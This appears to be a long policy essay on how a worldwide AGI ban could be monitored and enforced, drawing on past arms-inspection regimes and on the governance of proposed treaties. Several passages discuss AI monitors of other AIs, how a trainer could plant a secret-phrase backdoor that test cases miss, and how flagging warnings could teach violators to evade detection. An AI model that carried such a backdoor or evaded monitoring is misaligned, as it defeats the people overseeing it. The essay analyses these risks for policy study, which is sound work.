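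Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the two camps mainly disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he expected superintelligence by 2030. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction would let a few governments shut down everyone's computing, including their own. He thinks this is much safer than letting them cut off only the people they dislike. The enforcer of an imposed ban would have the more dangerous power, because it would disable its rivals' machines and keep its own.

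### Letting an AI do the watching

If people mainly fear officials reading their private messages, an AI could read the messages instead and report only violations. Plan A already relies on something similar for AIs. According to Astral Codex Ten, AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the AIs in Plan A's data centres did and refer anything suspicious to humans. A ban on AGI could extend this monitoring to researchers' code, users' conversations, and eventually whatever ran on home computers.

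The AI would see more than a human inspector, because it could read all of the material instead of a sample, though officials would see much less. If the AI could report only "violation" or "no violation", nobody would learn about a user's illness or a company's plans. But officials would need evidence before arresting anyone, so somebody would have to open the file whenever the AI reported a violation. Privacy would therefore depend on how often the AI reported violations by mistake.

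A commenter on the critique of Plan A suggested that a program warn users when it kept a conversation because it touched on something hazardous, such as biological weapons, and delete the record if the conversation proved harmless. That would protect honest users and let them complain. The warnings would also show violators what the program flagged, so a secret AGI project could learn to avoid it.

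Replacing people with machines would remove an existing safeguard. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) imagines that AI agents have taken over the work of the US tax authority and that its leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Even a well-behaved agent might not realise this, because it would see only its own case. A human tax inspector who reads the news may notice that all the targets belong to the same party. A ban enforced by AI agents would have the same problem. Officials could label their opponents' research as forbidden, and each agent would correctly investigate only the file it was given.

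### How outsiders could check the machine

Outsiders would need to know that the AI reported what it was supposed to report and nothing else. They could start by agreeing on one version of the program and publishing its hash, so that inspectors at each site could confirm that nobody had replaced it. Its instructions would also have to be public, because an AI told to look for dissidents could send the same one-word reports as one told to look for illegal training runs.

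Testers could also check the AI with planted cases. An AI that missed 1% of violations would have about a 5% chance of catching 300 planted violations in a row, so a perfect score would be good evidence that it missed less than 1%. Rare false alarms are harder to measure. To show with the same confidence that the AI wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent person in a million, testers would need to run about three million innocent cases with no false alarms.

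Planted cases would not reveal a deliberate flaw. Someone who helped train the AI could teach it to ignore any project that included a secret phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase would never trigger the flaw. Nobody can yet reliably find such a flaw by inspecting a model's weights. Using several AIs from rival countries would help, because a conspirator would have to corrupt all of them. The AIs would have to be independent of one another, as with the separate permissions in Bostrom's structured transparency.

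In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of Plan A's authors accepts a related limit. Plan A's transparency rules would let outsiders read nearly all of a company's training code but only some of its training data. Most of the data would sit in a closed database that only AIs could fully audit. The public would have to trust those AIs, and Plan A's designers have a decade to make them trustworthy. An enforcer who imposed a ban suddenly would need that trust on the first day.

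### Ten guilty people in a million

Even a very accurate AI would flag mostly innocent people if violations were rare. Suppose it watches one million people, ten of whom are working on a forbidden AGI, and it detects 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be guilty.

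The result depends heavily on how many people the AI watches. The table keeps the same ten violators and the same accuracy:

| People watched | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 9.9 | 300 | 1 in 31 |
| 1 million | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 9.9 | 80 million | 1 in 8 million |

The top row uses roughly the number of people who can advance the most capable AI systems, a figure in the middle of Scher's range. Investigators could easily look into 310 people. If each case took a working day, the 10,000 in the second row would occupy about 40 investigators for a year. The cases in the bottom row would occupy more than 300,000 investigators and put about as many people as live in Germany under suspicion to find ten people. This is a strong practical reason to inspect chips and known researchers for as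 long as that is enough.

If a second AI were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, requiring both to flag a person would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to about 100 and still catch an average of 9.8 of the ten violators. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, every AI might flag a safety researcher who studied dangerous training methods, or a film studio with an unusually large cluster.

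The enforcer could instead make the AI more cautious about accusing people, but it would then miss more violators. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. An enforcer who believed that one missed project could kill everyone would probably accept more false alarms instead.

False accusations would accumulate over time. If the AI reviewed everyone once a year and its errors were independent from year to year, an innocent person would have a 40% chance of at least one false accusation over 50 years. Under a permanent ban, most people who lived long enough would eventually be falsely accused. If the AI instead repeated the same errors each year, the false accusations would fall repeatedly on the same few people rather than eventually reaching most of the population.

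Better lie detection could quickly clear innocent people flagged by false alarms, but only if its own error rate were very low. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that agreements will become more stable once lie detection works well, because anyone planning to cheat would need an excuse to refuse the test. But the test would be more intrusive than reading someone's messages, and innocent people who refused it on principle would look guilty.

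False alarms matter much less when an AI monitors computations instead of people. If it wrongly flags a computation, inspectors can run it again, and the owner loses a little time. A 1% error rate could therefore be quite acceptable, though it would be intolerable for judging people.

### When the enforcer's own AGI does the monitoring

Someone who had just carried out a pivotal act could use their AI to do the monitoring. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system of this kind, called an "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems around the world, and able to stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its task. It would hold back more advanced AI until people understood it better, but it would give up control within 200 years, so the ban would be very long but not permanent.

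Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has described why somebody might want to prevent the spread of AGIs even after solving the alignment problem. If developers learn to build AGIs that follow orders, many people may end up with one under their command. Each AGI could hide and improve itself, and whoever attacked first would probably win. Preventing the spread would avoid that situation, but Herd expects doing so to be difficult, and either risky or bloody, unless one developer pulled ahead very quickly.

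In an online discussion of how to keep AGI from spreading, a supporter of AI surveillance thought hardware controls had little chance, because governments were not adopting them and better algorithms would soon make them ineffective. An opponent replied that lack of political support was an even greater problem for universal surveillance, which may be the least popular policy in the world. The opponent also doubted that surveillance would work, and put the chance that it was technically possible at no more than 70%, because nobody knows exactly which actions lead to an AGI and so nobody can be sure that an AI would recognise them. Failed states, civil wars and criminal gangs would also leave places where the enforcer had no sensors or police.

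A sufficiently capable AGI might overcome some of this by placing its own sensors in a failed state and detecting combinations of purchases and messages that no human analyst would connect. The supporter of surveillance worried instead that nuclear powers might issue threats once they saw one country taking control of the future, and that somebody might respond foolishly. An AGI that could find every hidden cluster would not necessarily prevent such a confrontation, and might provoke it.

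The monitoring could be almost invisible. If an AGI read everything but reported only the violations it found, most people's lives would not change, and they might never learn what it had read. It could also investigate the cases it flagged, so it would not need 300,000 investigators. But it would then decide by itself who was guilty, and nobody else would know how often it was wrong.

Monitoring by an AGI would carry risks even if the AGI were aligned. An AGI that obeyed its owner would search for dissidents as readily as for hidden chips if asked. One that refused such orders would have to judge for itself which orders were abuses, and the owner might then be unable to correct it when it judged poorly.

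Checking such a monitor would be harder than checking any monitor in Plan A, where American and Chinese AIs can watch each other because they have similar abilities. Under a ban on rival AGI, no one else would have an AI that could match the enforcer's. The enforcer could let other governments examine a copy of its AGI in a sealed facility, plant test cases and read its instructions. But they would be using weaker AIs to look for anything the AGI was hiding, and they could do so only as long as the enforcer allowed it.

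## What do past inspection regimes show?

Nobody has ever imposed a weapons ban on the whole world and used inspections to check compliance. The closest precedents are Germany after the First World War and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the victors banned certain weapons and sent inspectors to look for them. These cases resemble what might follow a pivotal act, because both governments accepted inspection only under threat. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have lasted much longer, but most of the countries that join them do not want the weapons.

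### Germany, 1919 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines, chemical weapons or an air force. French, British, Italian, Belgian and Japanese officers supervised the disarmament. The treaty's articles, reprinted in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, allowed them to go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked and required Germany to pay for their work.

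Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections in Germany by about 400 officers. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed nearly six million rifles and more than 13,000 aircraft. In a later general inspection, the Allies made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found that Germany had complied with 95% of the terms.

Much of the remaining 5% was out of the inspectors' reach. The German army, which had begun planning in 1920 to rearm, moved forbidden work abroad. Germans worked on tanks and poison gas and trained fighter pilots in the Soviet Union, while submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The army did not tell its own government how much it was doing. The treaty also set no limit on military spending, so Germany could invest in research and design better warships within the permitted size. Tanner doubts that the secretly trained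 troops made much difference to German strength in the late 1930s, but considers the secret research and weapons testing more serious.

The Allies also disagreed about what the inspections were for. France wanted to keep Germany weak, while Britain wanted to restore normal relations with it. When they jointly threatened in 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, the Germans disarmed faster. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied it over unpaid reparations, and the Germans responded with passive resistance that stopped most inspections for almost two years.

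By 1926 the Allies had signed a security pact with Germany and admitted it to the League of Nations. That December the *Manchester Guardian* reported Germany's secret military work in the Soviet Union, after German Social Democrats leaked it. The Allies agreed within days to withdraw the inspectors anyway, and they left on 31 January 1927. Marshal Foch, the French commander who oversaw the inspections, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's report that week, *Momentous Transition*, said this was untrue and that Foch knew it.

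The League of Nations took over supervision of German disarmament from the Allies, but its observers had no right to inspect sites, and they had gone by 1930. In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. The Allies already knew about serious violations when they stopped inspecting, so better detection alone would not have saved the system.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

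After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, UNSCOM, inspected everything except the nuclear programme, which went to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had complied. Many people expected the job to take no more than a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM.

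Iraq declared 53 long-range missiles and said it had no biological weapons programme. The United Nations chronology of what followed mostly lists obstructions. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraq held a team of inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to hand back documents about nuclear weapons. The following March, Iraq admitted that it had had another 89 missiles and said it had secretly destroyed most of them.

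Iraq's biological programme stayed hidden the longest. By July 1995 UNSCOM had enough evidence to make Iraq admit that the programme had been offensive, but Iraq still denied putting germs into weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. His defection prompted Iraq to admit to the weapons and lead inspectors to a large collection of documents stored on a chicken farm. Exposing this major programme had therefore taken four years, even though inspectors had the right to go anywhere.

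The part of the Iraqi system most like a permanent ban was "ongoing monitoring and verification", which had no end date. It used cameras, repeated visits and checks on imports to make sure that factories with peaceful uses did not go back to making weapons. Iraq called the plan unlawful in 1991 and accepted it only in November 1993. In November 1995, after monitoring had begun, Jordan intercepted guidance parts for banned missiles on their way to Iraq, and UNSCOM recovered similar parts from the Tigris. UNMOVIC was therefore too generous when it reported that Iraq stopped its forbidden missile projects once monitoring began and resumed them only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

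Support for the inspections weakened as they went on. UNSCOM relied on staff and equipment lent by governments, which added to the suspicion that it served American intelligence. Iraq closed presidential sites to inspectors and for a time expelled the Americans among them. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for three days. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* recounts that they justified the attack with an UNSCOM report that the Security Council had not yet had a chance to discuss. UNSCOM had withdrawn its inspectors before the bombing, and they never returned.

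The Council created UNMOVIC a year later, with staff employed by the UN, but Iraq did not let its inspectors in until November 2002, less than four months before the American-led invasion. The Council closed the commission in June 2007, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations (2007). The Arms Control Association reports that Iraq still had scientists with weapons expertise and more than 7,900 pieces of equipment that weapons programmes could use.

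### What Iraq had really done

The United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed that the country still had chemical and biological weapons. About 1,700 people then searched the country and found no stockpiles. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concludes that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", though Saddam meant to rebuild it once sanctions ended.

In testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005), Charles Duelfer, who led the search, said that Iraq's ability to build a nuclear weapon had decayed steadily for 12 years, even though Saddam tried to keep his scientists together. But he also said that Iraq had developed missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and could have resumed making mustard gas within months.

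For most of the 1990s, inspectors suspected Iraq of hiding weapons it had already destroyed. Iraq had destroyed them without witnesses or adequate records, and had lied so often that inspectors did not believe its denials. Saddam also valued the doubt because he thought it deterred Iran and his other enemies. Some of his closest advisers did not know whether the weapons existed.

UNMOVIC calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Suppose an enforcer thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a secret AGI project, and that a search would find such a project 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce it to about 4% if it also found nothing. An enforcer who believed that one AGI could kill everyone might attack even at 4%.

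An innocent government would find it even harder to clear itself under a ban on AI. Inspectors in Iraq could analyse the remains of missile engines, but a deleted model leaves nothing to analyse, and nobody can show that every copy has been deleted. A country that had once trained a forbidden AI might remain under suspicion for as long as the ban lasted.

### How long imposed limits last

The inspections in Germany and UNSCOM's work in Iraq each lasted about seven and a half years. If imposed inspections lasted that long on average and ended at a constant yearly rate, about one in 200 would survive for 40 years. Two cases are far too few for a real estimate, but neither is evidence that imposed inspections can last for decades.

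Other limits on defeated countries did last for decades. The volume Tanner edited describes controls on West German arms that lasted from 1954 to 1986 and limits on Finland that lasted from 1947 to 1990. By 1954, though, West Germany was joining the alliance that controlled it, and its new partners wanted it to rearm. Finland bought aircraft and missiles that its treaty prohibited, partly by reinterpreting the text. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria openly broke their limits because Stalin, whose government was supposed to help uphold them, was preparing for war with Yugoslavia.

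Tanner concludes that coercion keeps such arrangements from becoming lasting agreements. But Germany's experience after 1945 suggests that they can last if the restricted country gets enough security and status to stop wanting the forbidden weapons. An enforcer with an AGI could offer other countries wealth and protection, which might do more to preserve the ban than extra inspectors would.

### Nuclear safeguards

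The IAEA's inspections are the best evidence that monitoring can last. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. In the mid-2020s the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its regular budget was a little over €400 million a year, including roughly €150 million for verification. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that equipping data centres under Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, several times that annual figure.

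Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked whether declared material was still where it should be. Iraq took advantage of this by building a secret programme alongside its declared one, partly at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. They discovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council had given them much wider powers. In 2021, FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher enforcement, listed North Korea, Libya and Taiwan as other places that pursued secret weapons work despite safeguards. PNNL, a US government laboratory, acknowledges that the IAEA had not been equipped to detect undeclared activities.

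The Additional Protocol of 1997 was written to fix gaps in earlier nuclear inspections. Countries that adopt it declare much more, including uranium mines and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples from surfaces, where a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal what a building was used for. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but adopting one is voluntary, and a government planning a secret programme has a reason to refuse.

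North Korea built a nuclear bomb even though inspectors had caught it in a violation. In 1992, the IAEA found discrepancies in the country's first declaration of its nuclear material. North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its known plutonium production in return for fuel and reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which allows a country to leave on three months' notice if it believes its supreme interests are in danger. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning from the first discrepancies, and almost four years' from the withdrawal announcement, but none was willing to risk a war to stop it.

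Inspection has gone much better where the government had already decided to disarm. Kelley (2023), who took part in inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, reports that South Africa built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them in secret before declaring the programme in 1993. UNMOVIC notes that South Africa and Libya invited inspectors in and that the work went without incident. This makes the long record of nuclear safeguards less reassuring than it looks, because most of the countries that have complied for fifty years would probably not have built a bomb anyway.

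### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the stronger inspection powers on paper. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the host may not refuse. Scher points out that no member has ever made such a demand. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and expect a demand in return. Through routine inspections, however, inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023.

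Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken away the most dangerous of them by the middle of 2014. Inspection removed most of the arsenal, but in 2017 the Syrian air force still killed people by dropping sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN investigators blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. After the government fell in December 2024, the convention's inspectors said they suspected more than 100 sites of involvement in chemical weapons work, far more than the government had declared.

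The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, described the programme after defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

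Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would learn companies' secrets but probably not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. AI data centres present a similar problem. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme weakens the argument that large secret projects always leak, since it ran for well over a decade with tens of thousands of workers.

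### The plan to own the atom

In 1946 an American committee concluded that inspection alone could not prevent a nuclear arms race. Its Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that if countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each plant was secretly serving a weapons programme, and that rival governments would always want to come as close to a bomb as the rules allowed.

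The report proposed that an international authority should own or control the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safe work, such as medical research, under licence. An inspector who found a uranium plant outside the authority's control would not have to ask what it was for, since its existence would break the rules. The authority would do research so that its staff understood new methods at least as well as anyone trying to evade its controls. It would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs, and perhaps a year's warning before that government could build bombs.

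Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman appointed to present the American proposal to the UN, added penalties. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying the bombs first, discussing controls afterwards, and keeping the veto. As Soviet leaders saw it, Baruch wanted them to open their territory and abandon their own programme while the Americans kept their monopoly, under an authority that American allies would dominate. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Removing Baruch's penalties might not have saved the plan, because Stalin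 had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The idea of ownership applies well to AI. If only an international authority could own large clusters of AI chips, inspectors who found one elsewhere would not need to work out what it was computing. The consensual draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adopts part of this idea by prohibiting large clusters outside monitored facilities, but it leaves countries and companies as owners. A ban on rival AGI, however, would permanently let one party keep the dangerous technology while everyone else gives it up, which is the feature the Soviet Union rejected.

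### How AI compares

Nuclear weapons leave the clearest traces because they require uranium or plutonium, large plants and thousands of specialists. Biological weapons leave the faintest, and AI could come to resemble either. The table's personnel figures for the three kinds of weapon come from Duelfer's testimony about Iraq to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

| | People needed | What inspectors can look for | Time to produce a weapon or an AGI |
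|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Thousands | Reactors, enrichment plants, particles of uranium or plutonium | Usually years, but weeks or months with a stock of bomb fuel |
| Chemical | Hundreds | Purchases of ingredients, production plants, residues | Months for mustard gas, up to two years for nerve agents |
| Biological | A couple of dozen | Little that differs from a vaccine or animal feed plant | Short, because civilian plants are easy to convert |
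| AI | Perhaps hundreds, fewer if AIs do the research | Chips, data centres, electricity use | Weeks or months with enough chips, a decade or more without a chip industry |

At present AI is closer to the nuclear case, because a large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. But research needs far fewer chips, and Scher expects research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Chips also leave nothing like the particles that reveal a uranium plant. If a project wipes and removes its computers before inspectors arrive, the inspectors might find only that the building once had a large power supply.

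The number of sites would probably be manageable at first. The estimates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* imply roughly 2,500 to 5,000 machines worldwide, or two to four times as many sites as the IAEA covers. But better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability by roughly a factor of three every year, so inspectors could eventually have to cover ordinary offices and universities too. Nuclear inspectors have never faced a similar fall in the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

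A government could also violate an AI treaty faster than a nuclear one. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because turning the material into bomb parts would take roughly that long. A government that seized 100,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six hours. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about eight months on those chips, but less time with faster chips or more of them. Monthly visits would be too slow to catch some violations, so inspectors would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously.

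Scher and colleagues accept this danger to keep existing AI services running. Dismantling the chip industry might give other countries a decade or more to intervene, but the extra time would help only if they were prepared to act. North Korea's neighbours also had years to intervene, and it still built nuclear weapons.

Iraq's nuclear programme declined under pressure because thousands of specialists fell out of practice, and a banned AI industry might decline in the same way. But the inspectors' skills would decline too. UNMOVIC struggled to find people who had made chemical or biological weapons, because only a few countries had ever employed any. Fifty years into a ban on AGI, perhaps only people in the enforcer's own laboratories would have trained an advanced AI. The enforcer would have to keep teaching the forbidden skills so that its inspectors could recognise them in others, and any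 retired inspector could be recruited to a secret project.

The hardest part of past inspection regimes has been keeping governments willing to continue them. The Allies gave up inspecting Germany once its friendship became more useful to them. Duelfer describes how Saddam used oil sales to give countries and individuals a financial interest in ending sanctions, and notes that some Security Council members broke the sanctions they had voted for. A ban on AGI would create similar temptations, since a country that ignored violations could sell chips, attract researchers or share in what a secret project produced. Scher and colleagues expect that even leaders who support their proposed halt might one day weigh the risk that somebody is cheating against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

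An enforcer with its own AGI might escape part of this pattern. It would not need allies to supply inspectors, and its machines could keep monitoring long after the public had lost interest. Its owners could still change their minds, lose power or trade the ban for something they wanted more, as the Allies did in 1926. They would also have no partners who could slow them down when they were wrong. In 2003 Iraq no longer had the weapons that the war was fought over, but several Security Council members who wanted to give the inspectors more time could not stop it.

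## Would whoever ran the ban be a world government?

An enforcer that nobody could overrule would hold a power no government has ever had over the whole world, even if it used that power only against AI projects. Supporters of a ban tend to call the people in charge inspectors, while opponents call them a world government. The label matters less than who would make the rules, who would enforce them, and whether a country could refuse. Still, "state" and "world government" have fairly settled meanings, which help identify the kind of authority each design would create.

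### State, world government and singleton

The usual definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which describes it as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. A state may let others use force, as when it licenses armed guards, but it decides who may. Weber thought a state could be defined only by its means, not by its aims. On this view, an authority with one narrow purpose could be a state, but only if it controlled legitimate force.

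The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, lists four minimum features: third parties settle all disputes according to law, states disarm, a global legislature can enforce its decisions, and there is some central leadership. In 1946, Albert Einstein described a narrower world government that would judge conflicts between nations and have sole control of offensive weapons.

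Immanuel Kant feared that a single power ruling the world would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government expands. Scholars disagree about how widely he meant this to apply. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* reports Pauline Kleingeld's view that Kant opposed only the violent creation of a world state. The paper objects that violent origins do not make a state despotic, and that Kant himself accepted that civil society usually began with violence. If Kleingeld is right, Kant's warning applies to a ban imposed by force but not to one agreed by treaty.

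Nuclear weapons revived the question. Daniel Deudney, a theorist of international relations, argued in the 1990s that these weapons leave states as exposed to one another as individuals are without a government. Alexander Wendt built on this to argue that a world state is inevitable. Deudney now rejects a world state as impractical and prefers a system in which states restrain one another with no ruler above them.

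The term "singleton" is broader than all of these. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) applies it to any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent every threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code, if enough people followed it and enforced it on the rest. A machine might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise stay almost undetectable.

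The definition concerns what the agency can do, so an enforcer that could tax the whole world but never did would still be a singleton.

### The draft treaty's council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have an Executive Council govern the ban. Countries would join the treaty by consent, and it is meant to last only until superintelligence is safe to build. The council's first members would be the United States and China. It would approve inspections of suspected sites, set the budget and appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term, with a second term allowed. Council decisions would need every member's agreement, and each member could veto the technical body's actions.

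Other countries have little say. The council may invite some of them to its debates, and any of them may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore the suggestions. An amendment takes effect for everyone once the council agrees on it. The two founding members together have about a fifth of the world's population.

The council also rules on alleged breaches. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres.

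Any member country may take such action on its own judgment if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence. It must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and it may not annex territory or change a regime. The council reviews the action, but the draft does not require a country to ask first. By Weber's definition the council is far from being a state, because it doesn't monopolise force or even decide in advance who may use it.

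The rules also apply unequally. Inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if both council members, the United States and China, agree. As written, either could therefore block an inspection of itself, which no other country could do. Scher and colleagues instead rely on the two governments' intelligence services to watch each other, and on the threat of force. The council would be a superior authority for most of the world, but closer to an ordinary arms treaty for its two members.

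A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence. Countries that never joined would be in much the same position. The draft reserves AI chips for members, on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone.

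Lifting the treaty's limits would also require both council members to consent, and the treaty has no expiry date. If China thought alignment had been solved and the United States did not, the halt would continue, even though everyone had agreed to a temporary one. China could withdraw, but it would have to give up the hardware it wanted to use.

### Plan A without a regulator

The AI Futures Project denies that Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China, would create a world regulator. Rodriguez and Cox say that each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. Daniel Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other stayed in constant contact and planned together. Séb Krier charges that a "cadre of elites" would decide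 which research to allow. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research directions, and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban.

This is close to the mutual restraint that Deudney recommends. The two powers share no legislature, court or police force, and each is safe from the other only because both are vulnerable.

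Other countries would have less protection. In Astral Codex Ten's account, they join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Scott Alexander calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the same attitude, arguing that the proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia treats the host countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign actors.

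The team's account of what happens when the two powers disagree has drawn the sharpest criticism. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a scene set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. Under the plan, countries generally ban whatever a majority of them think unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

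The critic replies that an agreement is supposed to limit what force can decide. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, for example, is meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. Plan A gives each power the means to wreck the other's economy but no procedure for settling the disputes that would lead to that. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and doubts the gap is an oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

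Nuclear deterrence also had a clear warning signal, since radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. The sign of a dangerous AI project might be a majority opinion among experts who are known for disagreeing. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt an enemy to strike first during a false alarm.

One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. The author added that the AI Futures Project would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one that worked, and that even the loose arrangement would be better than no deal. That last point seems right, but it doesn't meet the objection that a leader asked to put the economy at a rival's mercy would want to know the rules first. A country that cannot tell how a dispute will end may never sign. The missing procedure also means that the body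 running the ban would not be governing its two main members, because it could not settle disputes between them.

### One enforcer with its own AGI

Nobody has published a comparable design for a ban that one actor imposes after a pivotal act, so we have to infer how it would work from the idea itself. The enforcer would decide what is forbidden, use its AI to find violators, and stop them. It could consult other governments and give them seats on a board, but it could dismiss the board.

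| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Single enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the rules?** | The United States and China, by agreement | Each country for its own companies; Washington and Beijing bargain over common bans | The enforcer |
| **Who judges breaches?** | The same two countries | Each government for itself | The enforcer or its AGI |
| **Who uses force?** | Any member, with review afterwards | Either power, at the cost of its own data centres | The enforcer |
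| **Can a state refuse inspection?** | Only the two council members | The two powers can, by ending the deal; others risk losing access | Not effectively |
| **Can it leave?** | Yes, without its large clusters and under threat of force | Yes, but the data centres built under the deal are destroyed | No |
| **Who decides which AIs are forbidden?** | The technical body, subject to either power's veto | National regulators, then the two presidents | The enforcer |
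| **Who can change the regime?** | The two council members together | The two powers, by bargaining | The enforcer |

The row on forbidden AIs doesn't show how much power comes with defining them. Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so in practice the treaty limits computing power and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits is aiming at superintelligence. Whoever sets the limits therefore decides what is illegal. An enforcer banning AGI would have the same discretion, because it could choose among competing definitions of AGI.

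### An authority over one subject

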